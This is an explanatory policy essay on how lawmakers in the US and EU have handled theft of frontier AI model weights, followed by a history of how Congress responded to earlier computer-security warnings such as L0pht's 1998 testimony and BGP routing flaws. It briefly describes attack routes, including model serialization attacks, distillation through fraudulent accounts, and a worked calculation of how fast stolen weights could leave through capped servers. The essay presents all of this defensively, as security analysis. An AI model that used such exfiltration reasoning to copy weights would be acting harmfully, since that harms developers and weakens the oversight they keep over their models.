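The most detailed public account of how to protect weights came from RAND in May 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people then working at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. For each group they described a security level, a set of measures that would probably stop it.

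| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

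RAND advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and to let fewer people reach them. It recommended that staff and software use a model only through interfaces that prevent copying of the weights. It also advised companies to set up a programme for detecting disloyal or compromised employees, and to pay outsiders to attack their defences. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so transferring them may attract notice, but an engineer can remember the main points of the design.

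Most of RAND's advice is as dull as PyPI's recommendations after the LiteLLM attack. It was also meant for companies, since RAND left government action out of the study. A legislative aide who read it would have found a clear account of the problem but no bill to support.

### From a playbook to section 6601

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, dated 11 June 2025, would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. Four House members, two from each party, led the bill. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

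The House bill got no further on its own. A year later, the June edition of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced. By then, much of its purpose was already law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy act, which routinely carries provisions that could not get floor time by themselves. President Trump signed the 2026 act on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directed the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft, but in far looser terms than the bill.

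| | House bill of June 2025 | Section 6601 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States only |
| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Where to look for weaknesses | Advanced data centres and leading developers | Advanced AI technologies and their supply chain |
| Model weights | Named | Not named |
| Security that would need heavy government involvement | Identify it, and analyse a hypothetical government-run AI project | Left out |
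| Consulting companies and researchers | Required, with interviews and site visits | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | None |
| Publication | A public version required | Classified or unclassified, for recipients the NSA director thinks appropriate |

Section 6601 kept the central idea that the government's best codebreakers and hackers should tell AI companies how thieves are likely to get in. It also kept the duty to focus on weaknesses specific to AI. The addition of sabotage probably came from the Senate version. FedScoop reported that the senators wanted the playbook to cover threats to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of AI systems, and section 6601 uses the same phrase.

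The final law dropped the House bill's deadlines and its hardest question, which was how much security a company could achieve without the government's direct involvement. With those deadlines, a law signed on 18 December 2025 would have required a progress report by 18 March 2026 and a public playbook by 14 September. Members of Congress would then have had the playbook during the argument over that summer's AI incidents. The House bill would also have required the NSA to answer the question about company security, which RAND had raised because it thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

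### Contractors and jailbreaks

Two more sections of the same act cover the Defense Department's own AI. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats the policy must address, including jailbreaks, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks". Congress included the last of these despite its dull name. In such an attack, someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when another person loads the file.

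Section 1513 deals more directly with theft. The department must write a security framework and then change its purchasing rules to require AI contractors to follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly includes model weights in the technology to be protected. The most capable systems should get protection similar to that for national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence and military command. The Secretary of Defense must also weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

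A contractor has a strong reason to comply because it can lose the contract. But the section covers only models that the department acquires, so a company that never sells to the military has no duty under it, however capable its models are.

RAND had published a guide to such choices in 2025. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical works and health care. They compared four ways to improve security at AI companies:

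| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a government body enforces | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. On their scale, section 1513 belongs with the conditions on federal sales and section 6601 with voluntary cooperation. Congress enacted nothing like the enforced standards, which Mitch and colleagues thought most capable of stopping states.

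All three sections also fit Lewallen's account of how Congress acts when authority is unclear. Section 6601 amends the previous year's intelligence act. Section 1512 calls for industry-recognised frameworks, and section 1513 requires the department to build on existing NIST documents and its own contractor certification scheme wherever feasible. Building on existing rules saves time and spares companies a second set of paperwork, but rules for ordinary networks may not be strong enough to protect model weights that a foreign state might spend years trying to steal.

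### How much of this was RAND's doing

RAND's influence on these provisions can be only partly traced. The best clue is a clause in the House bill that would have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect AI models from states and other well-resourced attackers. RAND runs several federally funded centres, and its 2024 report closely fits the description. But the bill didn't name RAND, and the enacted section left the clause out.

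Other resemblances are weaker. Section 6601 calls for strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover", which are the main steps of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, and RAND drew on that framework too. Section 1513 has a paragraph headed "Security levels", but the phrase is common among security specialists. Another organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it had "directly advocated" for a provision on procurement, apparently section 1513. RAND very probably influenced the House bill. Its effect on the statute is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

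### What the Pentagon and the NSA owed

The department's policy under section 1512 and an update to Congress on section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026. A fuller report on the department's AI security was due on 31 August. These documents go to congressional committees, and neither section requires anyone to publish them. The NSA may keep its guidance under section 6601 classified and has no deadline for it. The NSA joined the September warning about distillation, but that warning did not concern stolen weights.

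So the absence of a public document proves little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, reviewed how the department was carrying out the act and had the same difficulty with another section, which required the department to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to prepare for future AI. By 30 June no public material showed whether it had done so, and the act didn't require the department to tell anyone. Basumallik and colleagues expected that Congress would have to press the department about section 1513 as well, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put speed ahead of caution in his AI strategy.

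Pressing requires staff who know what the law contains. They use two-page guides like the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512 when they are in section 1513. The mistake is minor and easy to make, but if Congress's own researchers can confuse two neighbouring sections, a staffer with several other subjects to cover probably won't notice that one of the reports is late.

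### Letters, a hearing and another bill

In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent letters, which Banks's office published, asking nine companies whether they believed they could "robustly secure model weights" from Chinese attackers. This is probably the most useful question any legislator has asked on the subject, since a company that answers honestly must either admit weakness or express great confidence. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the senators also asked, among other things, how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them could access the weights.

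The letters treated theft as espionage, so they asked about nationality. RAND advised cutting the number of people with access, whoever they are. Asking about nationality may find some spies, but it would miss an American with debts or a criminal who has stolen an employee's password.

Representative Latta's office published a letter about an incident that came closer to weight theft, in which unauthorised users had reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside supplier's systems. The letter noted that this was not weight theft, but predicted that restricted models would become targets as soon as people knew what the models could do.

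The House Intelligence Committee's hearing of 21 July covered threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including drones, foreign influence campaigns and spying on AI companies. According to DiMolfetta, Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's spy service would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that work against foreign spies had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism had taken the resources. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, used part of his time to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

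The witnesses wanted the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies. DiMolfetta noted as a precedent that recent executive orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting quantum computing research from foreign spies. The White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but had set up no equivalent programme. The kill-switch bill, which followed two days after the hearing, covered models that get out of control, not theft.

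Around 1 October, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI about weight theft. He asked for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to obtain their weights and for details of their defences, according to CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. Like the senators, he could not compel the companies to answer. Khanna said national security and the economy had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. A count of attempted thefts would be valuable because most public argument about the danger relies on calculations and comparisons with other industries.

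Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, the AI Security and Innovation Act would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, apparently a renamed version of CAISI, with a director in place within three months. The center would get $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 technical specialists outside the usual civil service pay rules. Its duties include improving defences against seven threats, a list evidently taken from section 1512, which is already law and names the same threats in the same order.

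The list does not explicitly include the theft of weights. It includes "model extraction", which usually means copying a model through its answers, and "data leakage", which covers weight theft only loosely, if at all. Companies would volunteer for the centre's tests, and no government could regulate them using the information they supplied. The centre could not make rules and would close after five years.

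### Europe's code

The strongest anti-theft measures for ordinary commercial models were written outside any legislature. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to protect them adequately against cyberattack, but leaves most of the details to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office drafted the code in consultation with hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

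Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to keep a register of every device that holds the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the stored copies and limit who can access them. They should also screen staff for insider threats, tighten the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights, and have independent specialists test the defences. A company can use other methods if they work as well. It doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, which is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead.

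RAND's influence is easier to see here than in Washington. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts set a minimum of RAND's level 3 or an equivalent. The final version drops that minimum and has each company set its own security goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the company expects. Campaigners complained during the drafting that model developers had better access to the experts than other groups, but nobody has shown that this is why the reference to RAND disappeared.

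Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets its binding duty under the AI Act. American companies that sell their models in Europe therefore have a general duty to protect weights under European law, but no such duty at home. Legislators wrote only the general requirement and specialists added the register and the encryption, so those measures didn't depend on members of the European Parliament taking an interest in them.

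### Two louder subjects

A bill against intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, became law in eleven months. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Teenage victims spoke about classmates who had made fake nude pictures of them, and Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. The Senate passed it without objection, the House voted 409 to 2, and the president signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

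The playbook bill became section 6601 faster, in about six months, but the result is much weaker. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a website that ignores a victim's request, while an AI company faces no penalty for ignoring the NSA's guidance. Much of this difference may come from the subject. Almost nobody defends the images in public, they have obvious victims, and several large platforms supported the bill against them. Publicity does not guarantee that a bill will pass, though. Steptoe's June list included a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, which had passed only the Senate, and one on deceptive AI in elections, which had only been introduced.

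Distillation is a closer comparison because it is also a way of copying American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). OpenAI told the House China committee the same month that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek. Officials responded quickly:

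- In April the White House issued a memo about industrial-scale distillation. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026) shows that members pressed witnesses about it at a hearing on 16 April.
- On 29 April two committee chairmen opened an inquiry into American firms' use of Chinese models, which the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) linked to the memo.
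- In September the NSA, FBI and CISA published the advisory that Townsend reported.
- In November the chairmen's report followed. One of the House Homeland Security Committee's findings was that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities taken from American models, and a group of its recommendations was about punishing those responsible.

Distillation is no easier to explain than weight theft, but it had named culprits, large numbers and two famous companies willing to complain in public. A company that discovers its weights were stolen has strong reasons to keep quiet, whereas an accusation of distillation embarrasses the accused more than the accuser. The companies also had a commercial interest in complaining, since distillation helps cheaper rivals.

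A committee could reasonably have given distillation priority anyway, because the companies had records of it happening on a huge scale, while CFi.CN's brief described the theft of complete weights as relatively rare. But the attention to distillation may have changed what legislators mean by theft. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Steptoe also listed, would have the State Department identify foreign organisations that copy closed American models through "model extraction attacks", for possible trade restrictions. Someone who read only the bill's title might think Congress was already dealing with stolen weights.

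### The case for staying quiet

The three sections of the defence act are evidence that dull findings may not need more publicity to get a hearing. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that since ChatGPT's release most successful federal lawmaking on AI has taken place in the annual defence bill. The 2025 act ran to 1,259 pages, and Kraus thought its AI provisions might get less news coverage as a result but still matter a good deal. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, was among those who noticed them. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) praised the security sections and explained how they fitted the company's own work.

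Low salience might help a provision pass, because it can go into the defence bill, which already has time on the House floor, and because it gives the parties less to fight over. In 2021 the commentators Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon gave the name "Secret Congress" to the large amount of bipartisan legislation that passes with little public attention. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators divided more sharply along party lines on subjects that the president had made a priority. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes a similar shift toward partisan division in state AI policy.

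Low public attention may also be helping the two parties agree on weight theft, though the evidence is thin. Members of both parties backed the playbook bill in 2025. In 2026 two Republican senators wrote to nine companies about weights, and five months later a Democrat wrote separately to five of the same companies. The parties can also agree on issues that get a lot of attention, as the vote on deepfakes shows.

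Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives the main warning about issues that get little public attention. It studies company takeover rules, a subject that interests almost no voters, in several rich countries. Organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. They had expertise that politicians lacked, they sat on the informal working groups that drafted the rules, and reporters tended to accept their account. Business did less well on executive pay, which angers voters. On this theory, when a subject stays out of the news, the decision goes to whoever has the resources to keep following it, not to neutral experts.

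AI companies want to protect their weights, their most valuable property, but would rather not have a regulator inspect how they do it. Culpepper's theory would therefore predict laws that help companies without imposing duties on them, and section 6601 and H.R. 9363 fit that prediction quite well. Section 1513 does impose duties, but only on firms that choose to sell to the military, and the department must consider the costs to them. The House playbook bill had a clause ruling out any regulatory action based on part of the NSA's work.

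None of this proves that companies asked for these terms. American legislators often include such clauses unprompted, and the Trump administration opposed new burdens on AI companies. ARI's success shows that a campaign group can also work quietly. But ARI has professional staff in Washington, and someone without them who finds a flaw in a company's storage system in their spare time is unlikely to know about a draft of section 6601 before it becomes law.

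### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Legislators could have a better reason for doing little. If a determined state can steal the weights whatever a company does, expensive rules would slow American developers without protecting anyone. The NSA couldn't prevent the theft of its own attack code, and AI companies have to let thousands of customers use the models they are guarding. RAND's fifth security level is meant to withstand an opponent with a thousand people and a billion dollars.

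Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has argued against this attitude, which he calls security doomerism. Defences don't have to be perfect to be worth having. A theft that takes three years and risks exposing a spy is much less attractive than one that takes a weekend. Model weights also lose value with time. If open models catch up with the leading closed ones in six to twelve months, as they usually have, a company that keeps its weights secure for a year has protected most of the model's value.

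RAND pointed out that the large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. For a rough example, suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and a server running it produces 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each. The server then needs to send out 8 kilobytes a second, or about 0.7 gigabytes a day. If the company capped each server at one gigabyte a day, customers wouldn't notice, and a thief using one server would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy the weights.

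However, a thief who controlled a hundred servers would need only 20 days if each server sent a different part of the weights. The cap also doesn't stop an employee with access to storage from copying the weights onto a disk and carrying them out. It therefore works only alongside other measures, such as keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, and monitoring total traffic. RAND's list and the EU code contain similar measures, all cheaper than a government-run laboratory.

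Congress narrowed section 6601 to state attackers, who are the hardest to stop. The House bill had also covered other well-resourced thieves, such as the criminal gangs at RAND's level 3, which ordinary commercial security has the best chance of stopping. Guidance on defending against states would probably help against gangs too, if the NSA chose to share it with the companies that needed it.

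## When legislators listen and little changes

Congress first legislated on the theft of AI models in December 2025, so it is too early to tell how much those provisions will achieve. Warnings about ordinary computer security go back much further, and legislators listened closely to some of them. The most famous is the testimony that seven hackers gave to a US Senate committee on 19 May 1998. The usual account, that politicians heard the warning and then ignored it, is only partly true.

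### Thirty minutes to take down the internet

The seven belonged to L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a Boston-area group that looked for flaws in commercial software and published them, partly to shame the makers into fixing them. They testified under hacker names such as Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue, mainly because they feared losing their day jobs, according to Timberg's (2015) history of the group in The Washington Post.

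Fred Thompson, who chaired the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked Mudge and his fellow witnesses whether they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. According to the committee's official transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), Mudge answered that one of them could do it alone, "with just a few packets". He said the attack would cut the big carriers off from one another, so that AT&T's network could not exchange traffic with MCI's, and that people would need a few days to work out what was going on.

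Not everyone believed this. Scott Bradner of the Internet Society told the Associated Press, in a report still available as CBS News' *Hackers*, that the carriers also had private links that outsiders couldn't reach. Space Rogue, whose real name is Cris Thomas and who later worked at IBM, recalled in an oral history by the security news site Decipher that equipment makers had patched the flaw before the hearing. Mudge had told Senator Joseph Lieberman that carriers knew how to stop the attack but wouldn't, because inspecting each packet would slow their networks slightly and give competitors an edge. Both accounts may be right, since a carrier can leave a patch uninstalled, and Mudge said there were dozens of such attack methods. But the senators probably left thinking that this particular flaw was more dangerous than it was.

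The senators were not bored. Lieberman compared the witnesses to Rachel Carson, who warned of the dangers of pesticides, and to Paul Revere. He asked the witnesses to write down what lawmakers might do. Thompson closed by saying of the government's weak security, "We are going to have to do something about it."

The last item of the morning was three reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Thompson told the hackers they would probably not find the reports shocking. GAO's staff had broken into the State Department's computers with free tools from the internet, and hardly anyone there had noticed. The Federal Aviation Administration had analysed the security risks of only 3 of its 90 air traffic control computer systems.

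### What the committee did with it

The committee held two more hearings that year. At the first, the CIA director warned of a "crippling blow" to national security (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Cyber Attack*, 1998). For the second, GAO reported significant weaknesses at all 24 of the largest federal agencies (reported in Nextgov, *GAO*, 1998). In October 2000 Congress passed the Government Information Security Reform Act, sponsored by Thompson and Lieberman, as part of that year's defence act. The reform act required every agency to run a security programme based on its own risks and submit to an independent evaluation each year. A stronger law replaced it in 2002, and an updated version of that law is still in force.

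These duties closely resemble what GAO had recommended to the State Department. They have little in common with the hackers' written proposals, which were to make software companies liable for insecure products, set up an independent laboratory to test software, and have internet providers discard traffic with forged return addresses. The law drew on the auditors' much duller reports, although L0pht had attracted the publicity. Much of the reason is that the committee oversaw government agencies and not the software industry. Thompson also thought the liability problem might resolve itself after the first massive lawsuit. L0pht pointed out in a written reply that standard software licences left customers with no claim beyond a refund, and Congress has never passed a general law to change that.

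One of the group's requests succeeded. The United States dropped most of its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, a change that software companies also wanted. Even the law on federal agencies worked slowly. A 2014 audit, listed by the National Security Archive (2019), found the State Department, whose computers GAO had broken into 16 years earlier, still out of compliance.

Four of the seven returned to Congress in May 2018 for a public discussion organised by two congressional groups. The Parallax's *20 years on, L0pht hackers return to D.C. with dire warnings* reports that all four thought security was considerably better. Mudge (Peiter Zatko) praised Google's and Microsoft's browsers, and others noted that companies now paid hackers for reports they had once ignored. Chris Wysopal admitted that the group had not foreseen hacking by governments, which had seemed "so theoretical",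 although Thompson had asked about it in 1998.

In 2018, Zatko complained about the flaw behind the famous 30-minute claim. He called the system that routes internet traffic a matter of public safety and asked why the government had left its security almost entirely to the market.

### The routing flaw from 1998 to 2026

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to announce which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol itself has no way to check that an announcement is true.

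IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) describes the best-known routing mistake. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing 256 of YouTube's addresses as its own. YouTube had announced them as part of a block of 1,024, and routers prefer the more specific announcement. When a larger carrier passed on Pakistan Telecom's announcement, YouTube's traffic from all over the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

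The remedy is a signed public record in which the holder of a block of addresses names the networks allowed to announce it. Other networks can then check each announcement against the record and reject any that don't match. Engineers began work on the system in 2006, and holders could get the necessary certificates from 2011. Valid records covered 54% of routes in September 2025 and 70% a year later. The check appears to work, since a typical route that passes reaches 596 of the monitoring points IPinfo counted, while one that fails reaches two.

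But the record names only the network where a route may begin, not the path the traffic takes afterwards. In a route leak, a network mistakenly passes on a genuine route to neighbours that shouldn't have it, and large amounts of traffic may go through the wrong place even though the record matches. ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026), in Russian, reports that a security company counted 11 leaks with global effects in the third quarter of 2026, but only one such hijack. The number of networks announcing other people's addresses was 38% lower than a year before. Wysopal told Decipher that a standard for securing BGP itself came out after the hearing but that nobody had adopted it.

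The FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, proposed routing rules 26 years after the hearing. Broadband providers would have to write confidential plans for securing BGP, and the largest would also have to report their progress every quarter. Industry objected strongly. The trade association USTelecom said the proposal would put lawyers instead of engineers in charge of security priorities, according to Communications Daily (2024). *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, an Internet Society post, argued that regulation would undermine voluntary work that was already succeeding.

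The proposal depended mainly on a recent FCC ruling that broadband was a telecommunications service, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024). A federal appeals court struck that ruling down in January 2025, and the FCC lost its main claim to authority over the subject.

The figures since then partly support the Internet Society. Most routes now have valid records without any American rule, but that took 15 years from the first certificates. Measured by addresses, almost 60% of the past year's gain came from China, where coverage rose from 4% to 83%. Outside China, coverage rose about five percentage points, slightly less than the year before. China's main carriers are state-owned, so official pressure may explain more of the jump than voluntary cooperation does.

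### Why attention was not enough

In 1998 no federal agency had the job of making software or internet routing secure. CERT could publish warnings but could not order anyone to act. When the FCC later claimed the job for routing, it lost its authority in court within a year. So a legislator who wanted to do something would have had to create the authority first, a much larger task than telling existing agencies to assess their own risks.

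Lawmakers also had no remedy to vote on. L0pht's suggestions were sensible but general, and Lieberman admitted that lawmakers lacked the expertise to judge them. The signed records for routes didn't exist until more than a decade later.

Competition, which Mudge raised, was the most important obstacle. Suppose each of 50 carriers could spend $1 million a year to filter out bad traffic, preventing $5 million of losses spread evenly among the customers of all 50. A carrier that filtered alone would save its own customers only $100,000, a tenth of what it spent, so no carrier would want to go first. If all 50 did it, they would spend $50 million and prevent $250 million of losses.

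A law binding every carrier would solve this without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage. But every carrier would notice the cost, while each customer would save too little to notice. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that rules of this kind pass only when somebody takes up the cause on the public's behalf, usually with help from a scandal or crisis. When Timberg asked Thompson for an explanation in 2015, Thompson said the problem was very difficult and offered "no immediate political payoff for anyone".

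The people involved also changed. John Glenn, who had been asking GAO to examine the Pentagon's computers since 1994, retired from the Senate at the start of 1999. L0pht joined a security company called @stake. Its clients, including L0pht's favourite target, Microsoft, expected the company to keep its findings private.

The year 2000 problem shows that dullness was not the main obstacle. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 99 became 00. Although the flaw was dull, American companies and agencies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Government Executive's *Y2K focus overshadows big security issues* (1998) complained that this work was distracting officials from security. But the year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline and a known repair, and an organisation that did nothing would mostly harm itself.

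Microsoft eventually changed for a similar reason. In January 2002 Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority, after a few major customers told him to improve it or lose their business. The hearing had not led to that change. The US government is also a large buyer, and after the next crisis it tried to use its buying power.

### Lists of software ingredients

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had broken into SolarWinds, whose Orion program thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. The hackers, who worked for Russian intelligence, had hidden code in Orion updates that about 18,000 customers installed, and they went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The breach was the kind of disaster that Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified alongside L0pht, had described to senators. According to the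 Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' summary, *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), he told them that few people would admit the need for drastic action until there were highly visible disasters.

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 asked companies that sell software to the government to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to state that they followed secure methods when writing the software. In 2018, Zatko and Wysopal had called for such lists to be compulsory.

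The list would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers altered SolarWinds' own code during production. The statement about secure methods was meant to address that kind of attack. The Log4Shell flaw in Log4j made the case for lists much stronger in December 2021, seven months after the order. Administrators spent weeks looking for copies of Log4j inside products whose makers often couldn't say whether they had used it.

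| Date | What the government did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The Commerce Department set out what a component list should contain | Still the basis for lists |
| September 2022 | The White House budget office told agencies to get signed security statements from suppliers, and let them ask for component lists | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
| December 2022 | Congress made component lists compulsory for makers of connected medical devices seeking approval | In force |
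| March 2024 | Officials published the standard form for the statements, with deadlines in June and September | Agencies may use it if they wish |
| January 2025 | A second Biden order required suppliers to send evidence, which CISA would check | President Trump removed this in June 2025 |

So the component list, the best-known part of the policy, was optional for most suppliers almost from the start. The form took nearly three years to arrive. In April 2024 GAO reported that agencies had completed 49 of the 55 tasks it checked under the 2021 order. But most of those tasks involved writing guidance, setting up committees and sharing information, which didn't make any product safer.

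When the budget office withdrew the requirement, it called the process "unproven and burdensome". This is a fair criticism of the statements, since companies signed their own forms and nobody routinely checked them. But the January 2025 order was supposed to add checks, and the administration had already removed them before they could start. Agencies can still ask for lists and statements, and companies can expect different requests from different agencies.

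Congress could have made the lists harder to withdraw. In 2022 the House's version of the defence act required the Department of Homeland Security's suppliers to provide them. Industry groups objected that the lists were not yet mature enough to be useful, and the final act left the requirement out.

The medical device rule survived, partly because the Food and Drug Administration already had to approve each device before a company could sell it. Since October 2023 the agency has been able to refuse applications that lack the list, without needing a new inspection system. The rule passed inside a spending act of more than 1,600 pages and got little attention outside the industry. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will extend a similar duty to most products with software.

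Component lists would also help with AI software. A company with an accurate list could have found out in minutes whether it used LiteLLM, but the list could not have stopped the company's computers from installing the poisoned version before PyPI blocked it.

### Institutions that need upkeep

The bodies that collect and pass on findings take ongoing work to run, and that work is at least as dull as the findings. Three of these bodies ran into trouble in 2025.

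The 2021 order also set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, the panel that reviewed the Log4j flaw. Its 2024 report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Few government bodies had criticized a major supplier so plainly. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign against telephone and internet companies. A year later the department had not replaced them.

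An inquiry into Salt Typhoon would have been useful because the hackers' techniques were ordinary. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) notes that they got into at least eight American companies through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, without using zero-days. It also cancelled a January 2025 ruling that had required carriers to secure their networks. The commission's new majority held that the ruling misread a 1994 wiretap law, and said that carriers had since agreed to patch faster and share more information. The majority may be right about the law, but nobody outside the companies and the FCC can easily check whether the carriers are keeping these commitments.

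On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract for the list of CVE numbers would run out the next day. CISA found the money that night and extended the contract for eleven months. Some of the programme's board members then announced a foundation to run it independently of any one government, and the EU opened its own database of flaws. The list survived the end of the extension in March 2026, but it still depends on government money. Unusually, security specialists noticed the threat at once and complained loudly. They use the list every day, whereas few people outside government relied on the review board in that way.

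The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of attacks with the government or each other. It expired on 30 September 2025, although hardly anyone in Congress opposed the idea behind it. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, had blocked a simple renewal because he wanted changes to protect free speech, and an unrelated government shutdown began the day after the law expired. Congress revived the law in November in the bill that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, a spending act in February extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies' lawyers thus had to plan for three expiry dates in twelve months. Paul objected on policy grounds, but the timing of each renewal depended on budget negotiations that had little to do with security.

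### The warnings nobody remembers

The Washington Post titled Timberg's article "A disaster foretold — and ignored". Because thousands of warnings are on file, a reporter who starts from a disaster can usually find someone who predicted it.

Knowing how things turned out also changes how obvious a warning seems. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance. Readers who had been told that the British won put it at more than half, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the facts they had read. People judge officials who failed to act on a warning with the same hindsight. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) found that American officials had plenty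 of signs of a Japanese attack, mixed in with many more signs that pointed elsewhere.

In November 2019 a researcher, Vinoth Kumar, told SolarWinds that the password to one of its update servers, "solarwinds123", was on a public website. The company acted on his report within days. After the attack, the press described the report as the warning that could have prevented it, but no investigator has shown that the Russian hackers used the password. The episode points to careless security at SolarWinds, but it is weak evidence that anyone ignored a warning of the attack.

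The Michelangelo computer virus did less damage than predicted. Its author programmed it to overwrite data on infected computers on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, told reporters that it might strike as many as five million machines. The story led news programmes, and people rushed to buy protection. On the day, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 computers were reported damaged. The warnings led some owners to remove the virus in time, but McAfee's figure could have been right only if they had removed it from millions of machines.

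The witnesses of 1998 also had a mixed record. Neumann told Senator Glenn that many satellite navigation receivers would fail on 21 August 1999, when an internal counter ran out. Some older car navigation sets in Japan did fail, but most of the world noticed nothing. In 28 years, nobody has taken down the internet for the whole United States. This doesn't prove L0pht wrong, because the group said only that somebody could, but carriers that spent nothing to stop such an attack have not yet suffered the outage the senators feared.

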